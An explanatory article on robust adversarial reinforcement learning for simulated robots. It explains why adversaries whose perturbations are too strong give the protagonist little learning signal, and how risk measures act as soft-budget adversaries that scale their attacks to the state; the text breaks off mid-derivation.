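# Adversarial training in reinforcement learning with state-dependent attack strength: why adversaries that are too strong teach little

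## Training an agent against a learned adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a controller (the protagonist), usually for a simulated robot, while a second learner (the adversary) disturbs it. The adversary gains exactly what the protagonist loses. Researchers use the method because controllers trained in a simulator often fail outside it, where, for example, the floor is more slippery or the robot is a little heavier.

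Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed this method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Its central idea, taken from control theory, is that an error in the model of a robot acts on the robot like an extra force. For example, if the floor has more grip than it did in the simulator, the effect is much like something pushing back against the robot's feet. Nobody can list every way in which a simulator might be wrong, but a program can learn to apply forces to the robot. Pinto and colleagues hypothesized that an agent that withstands the worst of these forces should also withstand many modelling errors.

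### The basic terms

Walker2D, one of their tasks, is a good running example. Its two-legged walker, simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has seven links and six motorised joints and moves only in a vertical plane. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, 17 numbers that give joint angles and velocities, and chooses an *action*, six numbers that drive the joints. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, which is higher the faster the walker moves forward.

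The agent learns to maximise its *return*, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

A *policy* π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network that turns a state into a probability distribution over actions. The *value* V(s) is the average return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy, and a learned estimate of Q is called a *critic*. The *advantage* of an action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the walker is tipping forward and V(s) is 200. If swinging the free leg forward leads to an average return of 230 and locking the knee leads to 90,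 the advantages are +30 and −110. Training makes the agent more likely to swing the leg and less likely to lock the knee.

### The game

In Walker2D, the adversary pushes the walker by applying a two-dimensional force to each foot, so its action is four numbers. The protagonist and the adversary see the same state and act at the same time. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. This is a two-player *zero-sum Markov game*. It is zero-sum because the two rewards always add up to zero, and Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and both players' current actions.

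Write J(π, ν) for the expected return when the protagonist plays policy π and the adversary plays ν. The objective is

max_π min_ν J(π, ν)

and it reads most easily from the inside. For any policy the walker might adopt, the inner part finds the pushes that hurt that policy most. The outer part picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. A pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone is a *Nash equilibrium*, and at such a pair it no longer matters whether the max or the min comes first. Games with finitely many states and actions always have one. Finding it is another matter, since the cost of exact methods grows exponentially with the number of actions, and a walker with six continuous controls has infinitely many.

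This objective rewards the adversary for any low return, whether or not the walker could have prevented it, so the adversary has no incentive to choose attacks that the walker can learn from.

### The alternating loop

Pinto and colleagues gave up on exact solutions and let the players take turns. Their algorithm, RARL, runs as follows:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both players act, keep the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards, and use them to update the protagonist. Do this a set number of times.
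3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new episodes, keep the adversary's actions and the negated rewards, and update the adversary in the same way.
4. Return to step 2 and continue for a fixed number of rounds (500 for the walker).

Freezing the opponent makes this practical because the learning player can then treat it as part of the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the update. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move a policy.

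The adversary has to keep learning, because a protagonist that always faced the same one could memorise its behaviour. The adversary can learn fairly clever pushes. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it pushed in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down to steady the pole.

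When the protagonist and adversary train in turns, the dynamics the protagonist faces change at every swap. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how the protagonist has to adapt to a new opponent before it has finished adapting to the old one, which makes its updates noisy and slows convergence. Alternating training has no general guarantee of convergence. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, cite earlier work in which RARL was unstable even on linear quadratic regulation, one of the simplest problems in control theory.

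The original results were still encouraging. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, on five tasks, and compared them with policies that TRPO trained without an adversary. They claimed that RARL made training more reliable across seeds, and that its policies coped better with changed conditions and scored higher even without disturbances. The last claim is surprising, and the evidence for it is mixed. The best RARL policy scored 5854 on the walker task, against 5418 for the best baseline, and 5444 against 5093 on the simulated cheetah. On Hopper and Swimmer, it scored about one percent lower than the best baseline, and both methods scored 1000 on the easy pole-balancing task. RARL's average score across seeds, however, was higher on all four of the harder tasks.

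To measure robustness, they changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction after training, and RARL policies held up better. They also froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. This *fresh-adversary test* is still used, and it is demanding because the new adversary can search for any weakness in the frozen policy. It somewhat favours RARL over a baseline that has never met an adversary, since the new adversary resembles the ones RARL trained against. The tests with changed mass and friction have less of this bias. When Reddi and colleagues ran such tests on 15 tasks with a newer learning algorithm, RARL's average return was 10.1 percent above that of an agent trained alone, a modest gain.

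### Where the adversary can act

One way an adversary can attack is by applying forces to the agent's body. Perturbation strength is then the size of the force, which the experimenter caps for each task. Reddi and colleagues chose their caps by hand. They allowed forces of up to 1.0, in the simulator's units, on the walker's feet, but the cap was 2,000 times smaller (0.0005) on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, because larger forces there made the protagonist's policy collapse completely. In one of their variants, they enforce the cap by clipping each component of the force separately.

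An adversary can also interfere with the agent's actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two ways of doing so, both with the adversary's influence capped by a number α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step, which resembles a sudden shove. In the noisy version, the robot carries out a blend, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. This is closer to a constant drag, or to a robot that weighs more than expected. With α = 0.1, if the agent sends a knee the command 1.0 and the adversary sends −1.0, the knee receives 0.8. At α = 0, the adversary has no influence and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

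Attacks on observations change what the agent sees without altering its body. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall. The true state s is unchanged, but the agent acts on a false state ν(s). The adversary must choose ν(s) from an allowed set B(s) around the true state, and this set caps the attack's strength. Experimenters often make the set a ball, so that strength is the distance between the true reading and the false one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses radii such as 0.3 for the cheetah. This problem differs from the Markov game above, in which both players see the true state and the adversary can alter it. It is also harder in one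 respect, because Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

Attack strengths can be compared within the same channel and task, but seldom across different ones. For example, a force of 1.0, an α of 0.1 and a radius of 0.3 have no common scale.

### Soft actor-critic and its two critics

Most later experiments replace TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The policy, or actor, maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for acting as randomly as the task permits. A temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. SAC stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, so it needs less new experience than TRPO; in the adversarial version each player has its own networks and its own buffer. A single critic makes errors in both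 directions, and the actor drifts towards actions that the critic happens to overrate. SAC therefore trains two critics independently and uses the lower estimate. Each critic learns to match the target

y = r + γ[min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) − τ log π(a′|s′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the policy picks there, and slowly updated copies of the critics supply Q₁ and Q₂. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. If the critics give 200 and 240, the target uses 200, which is 20 below the average. That is a sensible correction while the gap is small. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that an adversary widens the gap, and that the correction then turns into a lasting underestimate.

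### Three things called "risk"

The word *risk* causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because different authors use it for different quantities.

Wu and colleagues (2026) define risk as how close the current state is to failure, and they write the *risk function* R(s) by hand. For the walker, one term of R(s) is zero while the torso is at least 1.2 units high and grows as the torso sinks below that.

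In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) use "risk" to mean disagreement among value estimates. They train several critics on different samples of the data and measure risk as the variance of the critics' value estimates. The protagonist penalizes actions with high variance, and the adversary seeks them out. They also use "risk" in the everyday sense of rare catastrophes such as car crashes, for which the variance is meant to be a stand-in.

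In finance and robust control, risk usually refers to the bad tail of returns. A *risk measure* scores a distribution of returns by more than its mean. For example, conditional value at risk at level 10 percent is the mean of the worst tenth of returns, so for a hundred walks it is the mean return of the ten worst. Pinto and colleagues used this sense of risk when they described RARL as training on the worst percentiles. In their account, the adversary's maximum force corresponds to the percentile, and a stronger adversary pushes training further into the tail.

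One of these quantities can be high while the other is low. A walker lying on the floor is as close to failure as it can get, so R(s) is near its maximum, but critics trained on many such falls may give almost identical value estimates. An adversary that targets states with high disagreement would then no longer target the fallen walker.

### One cap for every state

For all the caps above, the experimenter picks one number for the task, and it applies in every state the agent passes through. Even Zhang and colleagues' B(s), which could vary with s, is in practice usually a ball with the same radius in every state.

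States differ greatly in how much disturbance an agent can absorb. Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can wipe out nearly everything the agent observes, and the agent will still recover. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. A walking agent is similarly vulnerable at every stride, when one foot is off the ground. If the adversary's strength is capped low enough for that moment, it may be too weak to teach the agent anything while both feet are planted. Raising the cap enough to challenge the agent in that stable position may let the adversary knock it over every time it takes a step. Pinto and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that very large forces make learning unstable.

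## How an adversary that is too strong stops the agent from learning

Training favours actions with a positive advantage. If the adversary pushes so hard that the walker falls whether it swings its leg or locks its knee, the two actions have equal advantages, so training doesn't favour one over the other.

### When every action has the same value

Policy gradient methods, such as TRPO, change a policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest. That direction is the gradient ∇J, and Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it has a simple form:

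∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. ∇π(a|s) is how the probability of action a in state s changes with θ. The adversary is frozen while the protagonist trains, which makes it part of the environment, so Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s against that adversary.

The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1. If some rise, others must fall by the same total, so the terms ∇π(a|s) add up to zero. Now suppose that every action in s has the same value c. Then

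Σₐ ∇π(a|s) c = c Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = 0

and the state contributes nothing to the gradient, however often the agent visits it.

For the tipping walker, swinging the leg has a value of 230 and locking the knee has a value of 90. If a small change in θ makes swinging 0.01 more likely and locking 0.01 less likely, the state contributes 0.01 × 230 − 0.01 × 90 = 1.4. Once the walker is on the floor, both actions may be worth 3, and the contribution is 0.03 − 0.03 = 0. Only the differences in value between actions within a state matter, so a state in which every action is worth 300 also contributes nothing.

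A state where all actions have equal value contributes zero to the policy update on average. Each update uses a limited sample of noisy returns, though, so such a state still adds random changes to the policy that cancel out only over many samples. In soft actor-critic, when a fallen walker's actions all have equal value, only the entropy bonus affects the policy in that state, and it makes the walker act more randomly. Since one network chooses the actions in all states, some of that randomness may spread to states where the walker is still standing.

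The gradient can also be very small when the values are only nearly equal. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a bound for a simpler setting, in which a language model reads a prompt (the state), writes an answer (the action) and receives one reward. For each prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most σ^(2/3) times a factor that depends on the model and the answer's length, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. If σ shrinks a thousandfold and that factor stays the same, the bound shrinks a hundredfold. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient can be tiny even when the model's answers are far from the best one.

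They also found this problem in practice in three of seven text-generation datasets, where many prompts had poor rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Higher learning rates and entropy bonuses were not enough to fix this. A short phase of imitating good answers worked better, and on some datasets imitation on 1 percent of the inputs was enough to reach 96 percent of the reward that full imitation made possible. The theorem covers one-step tasks, so it does not apply directly to a walker, but it suggests that an agent needs some successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

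### Unrecoverable and uninformative states

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied sepsis patients in intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They call a patient's state a *dead-end* if death is certain whatever treatments follow.

Their test for such states gives a reward of −1 for a step into a bad outcome and 0 for every other step, with no discounting. The optimal value of an action is then minus the lowest probability of a bad outcome achievable after it. If the best possible care after a treatment still leaves a 30 percent chance of death, that treatment has a value of −0.3. In a dead-end, every treatment has a value of exactly −1, and Fatemi and colleagues prove that this happens only in dead-ends.

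For a walker, motor commands replace treatments and a fall replaces death. A dead-end is then an *unrecoverable state*, in which no available action avoids failure. An *uninformative failure state* is a failure state in which all actions have nearly the same value, so further visits barely improve the policy. This phrase comes from Wu and colleagues (2026). A later section shows their plots of the states a walker visits in training.

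The two definitions overlap, but a state can meet one without the other. For example, under the usual reward for speed, a walker that is certain to fall may earn slightly more by falling forwards than backwards. The state is unrecoverable, but the actions still differ in value, so the walker can learn to dive, which increases its return without helping it walk.

A fallen walker may also be strong enough to get up but have a policy that has never done so. Q(s,a) depends on what the *current* policy does next. If that policy only thrashes, one good movement followed by thrashing earns no more than any other movement, so the agent learns nothing from the state yet, even though it could recover from it. Schott and colleagues warn of a similar situation, in which an agent under strong attack may stay trapped in a poor region with no means of escape.

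Whether a posture is recoverable also depends on how hard the adversary can push. A deep crouch may be recoverable against an adversary that can push with 10 newtons but not against one that can push with 100.

### The first fall and the hundredth

The first time the walker falls, it can learn a lot. Suppose the critic has never seen the floor and still gives the tipping state a value of 200. The walker locks its knee, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state worth 3. The critic's surprise, known as the temporal-difference error, is

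δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 1 + 0.99 × 3 − 200 ≈ −196

Training makes locking the knee less likely, lowers the estimate for the tipping state, and can also correct earlier actions. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that applies the same error to an action taken l steps earlier, with weight (γλ)ˡ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an action 20 steps before the fall still receives 29 percent of the error. The walker therefore learns from the fall to avoid the path that led there, so an adversary that causes the fall is useful.

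After a hundred falls along the same path, the critic predicts the fall, so the walker learns nothing more from its time on the floor. Whether it still learns anything depends on the choices it had earlier. If it sometimes swings its leg in the tipping state and stays up, swinging has a positive advantage and locking the knee a negative one. Each visit to that state then makes swinging more likely, until such falls become rare. But if the policy locks the knee every time, the value of the state is simply the value of locking. Locking then has zero advantage, and further falls teach the walker nothing.

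A walker learns nothing about balance from an adversary that can make it fall whatever it does. Suppose the adversary can force a fall from every state the walker can reach by step 50. Then every action at step 49 leads to a fall, and the actions have the same value apart from small differences in the reward collected as the walker falls. The same is true at step 48 and at every earlier step, so no earlier choice could have prevented the fall.

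Schott and colleagues' narrow bridge example shows why the agent's earlier choices matter. The agent can learn from attacks near the bridge to take another route if that route reaches the goal with only slightly lower return, but it has no better choice to discover if the bridge is the only way across.

The most useful states for training therefore lie just outside the unrecoverable region. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent that has entered a dead-end may wander for a while before it reaches a "death gate". The states next to the dead-ends may offer the last chance to avoid failure, so a warning probably matters most there. But a zero-sum adversary gains reward by pushing the agent from those states into a dead-end.

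### What falls do to the training data

Strong attacks also change which states the agent learns from. Suppose an episode can last 1,000 steps, but the adversary knocks the walker over at step 30 every time. If a fall ends the episode, 1,000 steps of experience cover the first 30 steps about 33 times, and the walker never reaches a steady gait.

In other versions the episode continues after the fall, so the walker is on the floor for 970 of the 1,000 steps. If soft actor-critic draws a batch of 256 steps from such data, about eight of them come from before the fall. The critic's updates then mostly fit the values of floor states, while the policy gets most of its useful signal from those eight steps. A replay buffer often holds a million steps, so the falls can stay in the training data long after the adversary weakens.

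This imbalance persisted in Razin and colleagues' experiments even though they used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales gradients. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the samples with almost no signal still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest.

The adversary often also has the easier job. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, argue that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. This is plausible for a walker, since the adversary needs to find only one push that works, while the protagonist has to respond well to every push. The adversary can therefore become much stronger than the protagonist even if both train for the same number of rounds. Zhai and colleagues warn that such an adversary biases the sampled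 data and can make the policy less robust.

### Success rates of 1 percent and 50 percent

The learning signal fades quickly as success becomes rare. Suppose an episode scores 1 if the walker stays up and 0 if it falls, and let p be the probability of success. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. At p = 0.01, a batch of 100 episodes contains no successes 37 percent of the time, so the algorithm has no differences in outcome to learn from.

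In the simplest case, success depends on a single choice, and the agent makes the right choice with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient is then dp/dθ = p(1 − p), which equals the variance of the outcome. If the agent follows this exact gradient with a step size of 1, it needs about 110 updates to raise its success rate from 1 percent to 50 percent, but only about five to raise it from 25 percent to 50 percent.

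*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity to choose training environments. It belongs to curriculum research, the study of what tasks an agent should practise and in what order. The paper scores each *level* (a particular maze, for example) by p(1 − p) and calls this score the level's *learnability*. It justifies the score partly by interpreting p as the agent's chance of a positive learning experience and 1 − p as its room for improvement. It also cites an earlier result that, in two simple settings, picking the level with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

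Their algorithm tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels. It outperformed established methods on four benchmarks, including a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. Several of those methods aim for levels with high regret (explained in a later section), but the scores they gave levels in practice tracked the agent's success rate, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

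Learnability is highest when the walker's success rate p is 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, but a zero-sum adversary's payoff keeps rising as p falls to 0. Strengthening the adversary therefore makes training more informative when the walker succeeds 95 percent of the time, but less informative once the success rate is below 50 percent.

Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula for tasks that reward the agent only for reaching a goal, but most walking tasks give a reward at every step. A varied outcome also teaches the agent nothing unless it depends on the agent's actions. If the adversary knocks the walker over in a random half of all episodes, whatever the walker does, then p(1 − p) is at its maximum and the walker has nothing to learn. Finally, p = 0 may mean that the task is impossible, or only that the agent has not yet found out how to do it.

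### The same push in two postures

How hard a push has to be to cause a certain fall depends on the state, and a standing robot shows by how much. The *linear inverted pendulum* is a standard simplified model of balance. It treats the robot as a single mass that stays at a fixed height, here 1 m, above a flat foot. Let x be the distance of the mass in front of the ankle, and u the point under the foot where the weight rests. The robot can move u with its ankle, but no further forward than its toes, at 0.1 m. The mass accelerates away from u:

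ẍ = ω²(x − u), with ω = √(g/height) = √(9.81/1) ≈ 3.13 per second

A push gives the mass a forward speed v. The robot's best response is to put all its weight on its toes, so that u = 0.1. If the robot holds that position, the solution of the equation contains a term that grows as e^(ωt), multiplied by ½(x − 0.1 + v/ω), where x is the position at the moment of the push. If this factor is positive, the robot falls forward. It can therefore survive only if

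v ≤ ω(0.1 − x)

A robot at rest and upright (x = 0) can survive a push of up to 0.31 m/s. If it is at rest but leaning, with x = 0.08 m, the limit is 0.06 m/s. For a 50 kg robot, these speeds correspond to forces of roughly 160 and 30 newtons applied for a tenth of a second.

An upright robot can withstand a 0.2 m/s push by shifting its weight at least 6.4 cm forward, but it will topple if it stops at 5 cm. Its actions differ in value, so it can learn from the push. When the robot is already leaning by 8 cm, the same push makes it fall even with all its weight on its toes. Its mass takes roughly 0.9 seconds to get half a metre in front of the ankle. A controller that acts 50 times a second will choose more than 40 actions in that time, and none of them can prevent the fall.

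The robot may still learn not to lean so far from falling in the leaning posture. That helps it stand still, but walking requires moving its weight past its toes at every stride. The model also leaves out stepping, which would let a real robot survive harder pushes.

No single cap on force works for both postures, because 160 newtons makes the leaning robot fall every time and 30 newtons hardly tests the upright one.

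### Experiments with strong attacks

Pan and colleagues give the most direct report of an agent that learned nothing. They trained a car in a racing simulator, with the protagonist and the adversary taking turns at full control for several steps. A crash or a stuck car brought a penalty of 2.5 points, while good driving earned small rewards. When the adversary took part from the start, the protagonist was "unable to attain any rewards", so the researchers let it practise alone first, a remedy that a later section examines.

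This fits the argument above, since an adversary with full control for several steps can leave the protagonist with a car that is already certain to crash. But Pan and colleagues give the observation in a single sentence to explain their training schedule, and they don't show a learning curve. A low reward under attack could also come from a policy that was improving but still losing.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) compared two attack strengths using the blended actions of Tessler and colleagues. The strong adversary had a 20 percent share of each command (α = 0.2) and the weak one had 1 percent (α = 0.01).

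On three simulated robots, agents trained against the weak adversary performed about as well in the original environment as agents given ordinary training. Training against the strong adversary made performance there clearly worse on some tasks, including the one-legged hopper and the cheetah. But when Liu and colleagues changed the physics, for example the robot's mass, the agents trained against the strong adversary held up better in most of the changed environments. Across other values of α between 0 and 0.2, performance in the original environment generally declined as α rose, though not steadily.

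Two measurement choices make these results less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues write that their "average performance" includes the adversary's perturbation, while many other papers measure performance without one. If the adversary was active during the test, a stronger attack would lower the score of even a perfect policy. Their comparison under changed mass also measures how much of its normal-mass score each agent keeps, which favours agents with low scores at normal mass. For example, an agent that drops from 1,500 to 1,200 keeps 80 percent of its score, while one that drops from 3,000 to 1,800 keeps 60 percent but still walks better.

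Even so, agents trained at α = 0.2 evidently learn something, because they hold up better when the mass changes. Strong attacks can lower an agent's score without stopping it from learning. An agent that expects hard pushes may correctly adopt a slower, wider gait, which lowers its score when nobody pushes it. An agent that has learned caution can therefore get the same score as one that has learned too little.

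### Unstable optimisation is a different problem

Training against a strong adversary can fail even with exact gradients, when neither sampling noise nor missing data can be the cause. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for linear-quadratic systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the costs are quadratic.

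One of their examples has a single number x as its state, which the protagonist tries to keep near zero:

xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ

The protagonist chooses u = −Kx and the adversary w = −Lx, so each player has one parameter to learn. Every step then multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. If this factor lies between −1 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero and the system is stable. Each step adds x² + u² − 2.0736w² to both the protagonist's loss and the adversary's reward, so the adversary is penalised for the force it applies.

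With K = −4.6 and no adversary (L = 0), the factor is 0.63, so the protagonist's controller works well. If the controller is then held fixed while the adversary learns, L rises, and once it passes about 2.5 the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no finite best response. Zhang, Hu and Başar used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, so overshooting was not the cause.

A better starting point does not always help. With K = −6.6, the protagonist can withstand the adversary's best response, which is L = −2.56. But if training then freezes the adversary at that value and lets the protagonist learn for long enough, the system becomes unstable again. This happens because the frozen adversary incurs a penalty of 2.0736 × 2.56² ≈ 13.6 for every unit of x², so the protagonist can lower its own total cost without limit by letting x grow, and its gradient leads it to do so.

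In both runs the gradient was exact and far from zero, whereas an agent among uninformative failure states has a gradient close to zero, even though better policies may exist. When the learning signal is lost, returns should stay low and flat, and the estimated advantages should be tiny. In an unstable run, returns are more likely to swing or collapse suddenly, and value estimates may become very large. Smaller updates can stabilize some unstable runs, but they make it even harder to learn from a weak signal.

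An adversary that always plays its best response does not have to destabilise training. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that their version of the algorithm converges to the Nash equilibrium if the adversary learns its full best response before every small step of the protagonist. The proof requires the initial controller to be *robustly stabilising*, which roughly means that it keeps the system stable against the worst disturbance the game allows. K = −6.6 meets this condition, but K = −4.6 does not. Once they had adjusted the weaker controller to amplify disturbances less, even simple alternating updates converged. This suggests that when a schedule delays the adversary, a protagonist that has only learned to balance undisturbed may not be ready for it.

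The theorem applies to linear systems. A walker is nonlinear, and its state cannot grow without limit because the walker hits the floor. But an unstable update can still ruin its gait. The walker then starts to fall in every episode and no longer generates the data that could have repaired the gait.

### Robots that can get up

A fall affects a robot differently if the robot can stand up again. Schulman and colleagues taught a simulated three-dimensional biped to stand up from lying on the ground. Their biped tasks required experience equivalent to one to two weeks of real time.

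For this to work, the robot must be strong enough to get up, the episode must continue after a fall, and the reward must increase with partial progress, for example with the height of the head. Otherwise, a policy that has never stood up may get the same reward for raising the robot's chest as for doing nothing. Rewarding partial progress makes even a clumsy first push-up score higher than lying still, so the actions no longer have equal values.

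Schulman and colleagues' biped had no adversary. An adversary that held the robot down could make all its actions equal in value again, while one that pushed gently might teach it to get up on uneven ground. A rule against attacking fallen robots would spare a robot that cannot get up much useless experience, but a robot that can get up would lose the chance to practice doing so under attack.

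## Risk measures as adversaries with a limited budget

An adversary with a limited attack budget can leave a fallen robot alone even without a rule against attacking it. The theory of such adversaries comes from the study of risk. An agent that maximises certain risk measures behaves exactly as if it faced an adversary with a limited budget.

### An adversary that pays for its influence

Suppose the simulator draws the next state s′ from a distribution p, and V(s′) is the value of that state. An adversary may replace p with another distribution q. It wants V to be low, but it pays for moving away from p. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

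KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s′) log[q(s′)/p(s′)]

which is zero when q = p and grows as the two distributions separate. If each unit of divergence costs 1/θ, the adversary minimises

E_q[V] + (1/θ) KL(q‖p)

Here θ is a positive number, and a larger θ means a smaller penalty on influence. It is unrelated to the policy parameters in the previous section.

To find the best q, set the derivative with respect to each q(s′) to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. The result is

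q(s′) = p(s′) e^(−θV(s′)) / Z, with Z = E_p[e^(−θV)]

so the adversary reweights each next state in proportion to e^(−θV). For this q, the divergence equals −θE_q[V] − log Z. Putting that back into the adversary's objective cancels E_q[V] and leaves

−(1/θ) log E_p[e^(−θV)]

This last formula is the *entropic risk measure*. It contains no adversary, and it scores a random outcome below its mean if the outcome varies. For small θ it is roughly the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives this derivation. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) establishes the equivalence for sequential decision problems and also covers a wider class of risk measures, each with its own penalty in place of the KL divergence.

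With θ = 0.2 and two equally likely next states, the adversary does the following:

| Values of the two states | Probability of the worse state after reweighting | Mean without adversary | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.88 | 5 | 2.83 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.55 | 9.5 | 9.475 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the weights are e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 for the good state and 1 for the bad one, so the bad state gets probability 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88. In the second row, the adversary could gain at most half a point, so it barely changes the probabilities. In the third row, the two states are equally bad, so it changes nothing. The adversary needs no hand-written rule to attack hardest where the states differ most in value, or to stop where the situation is already lost.

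Under a hard limit on the divergence, such as KL(q‖p) ≤ 0.33, the adversary uses the whole allowance whenever it can gain anything. It raises the probability of the worse state to 0.88 whether the values are 10 and 0 or 10 and 9. Unlike a hard limit alone, a penalty on the divergence makes the adversary adjust its attack to the state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls the version with a penalty "soft-robust", but warns that other authors use this name for something else.

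This adversary has three limits as a training partner. First, it can only change the odds of things that could already happen, so it can do nothing in a deterministic simulator. Second, θ multiplies the values, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a tipping walker has even chances of reaching a state worth 230 or one worth 90. With θ = 0.2, the adversary makes the worse state practically certain. Lowering that probability to the 0.88 in the first row would require a θ of about 0.014. Third, the adversary leaves the walker alone once it is on the floor, but the values differ most just before the fall. If θ is too large, the adversary forces the walker down much as an unrestrained one would.

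### Attacks on observations with a soft limit

The same formula works for an adversary that changes what the agent sees. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from a distribution p(s̃|s) of ordinary sensor noise, such as a Gaussian around the true state s. Their adversary picks the false observation s̃ with probability proportional to

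p(s̃|s) e^(−θQ(s, π(s̃)))

where Q(s, π(s̃)) is the value, in the true state, of the action that the policy takes when it sees s̃. (Their full formula also includes soft actor-critic's entropy bonus.) They write the exponent with a temperature, which is 1/θ. At a very high temperature the attack is plain noise, and as the temperature approaches zero it becomes the worst observation available.

The method approximates this distribution by drawing 64 noisy observations, evaluating how badly the policy would act on each, and picking one with the corresponding probability. This needs no extra simulator steps, so the method can learn from a replay buffer.

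The formula predicts that the attack weakens in uninformative failure states. If a fallen walker's actions all have nearly the same value, every false observation gets nearly the same weight, and the attack reduces to ordinary noise. An adversary limited only by a radius would still search for the worst observation, even if it lowered the return by only a thousandth of a point. Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments don't test this prediction, because they measure returns under attack but don't track where the attack weakens.

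Nakanishi and colleagues trained agents on four simulated robots, with a temperature that ended at 4. They compared these agents with ordinary soft actor-critic and with a smoothing method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which makes the policy act alike on similar observations. Ordinary soft actor-critic lost much of its return as attacks grew stronger. Nakanishi and colleagues' agents matched or beat the smoothing method at test temperatures from 4 to 2048, where attacks are no stronger than the one they had trained against. On the one-legged hopper, they did worse than the smoothing method at temperatures of 1 and below, where attacks are stronger than that.

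On the cheetah task, agents trained at a temperature of 2048, which is nearly plain noise, scored higher without attacks but were less robust when the test temperature was 24 or lower. Using a second type of attack that mixes uniform noise with the worst observation, Nakanishi and colleagues also showed that the adversary's effect depended on including it in both the critic's and the policy's updates. Leaving it out of the critic's updates made results more variable and less robust, while leaving it out of the policy's updates lowered performance.

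### One budget for a whole episode

In the examples so far, the adversary is penalized at every step, but it can also have a single budget for the whole episode. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that such a budget corresponds to conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst share of returns, such as the lowest 5%.

Their adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor δ, and the resulting probabilities must still add up to 1. Along every possible trajectory, the product of the factors must stay within a budget η:

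δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

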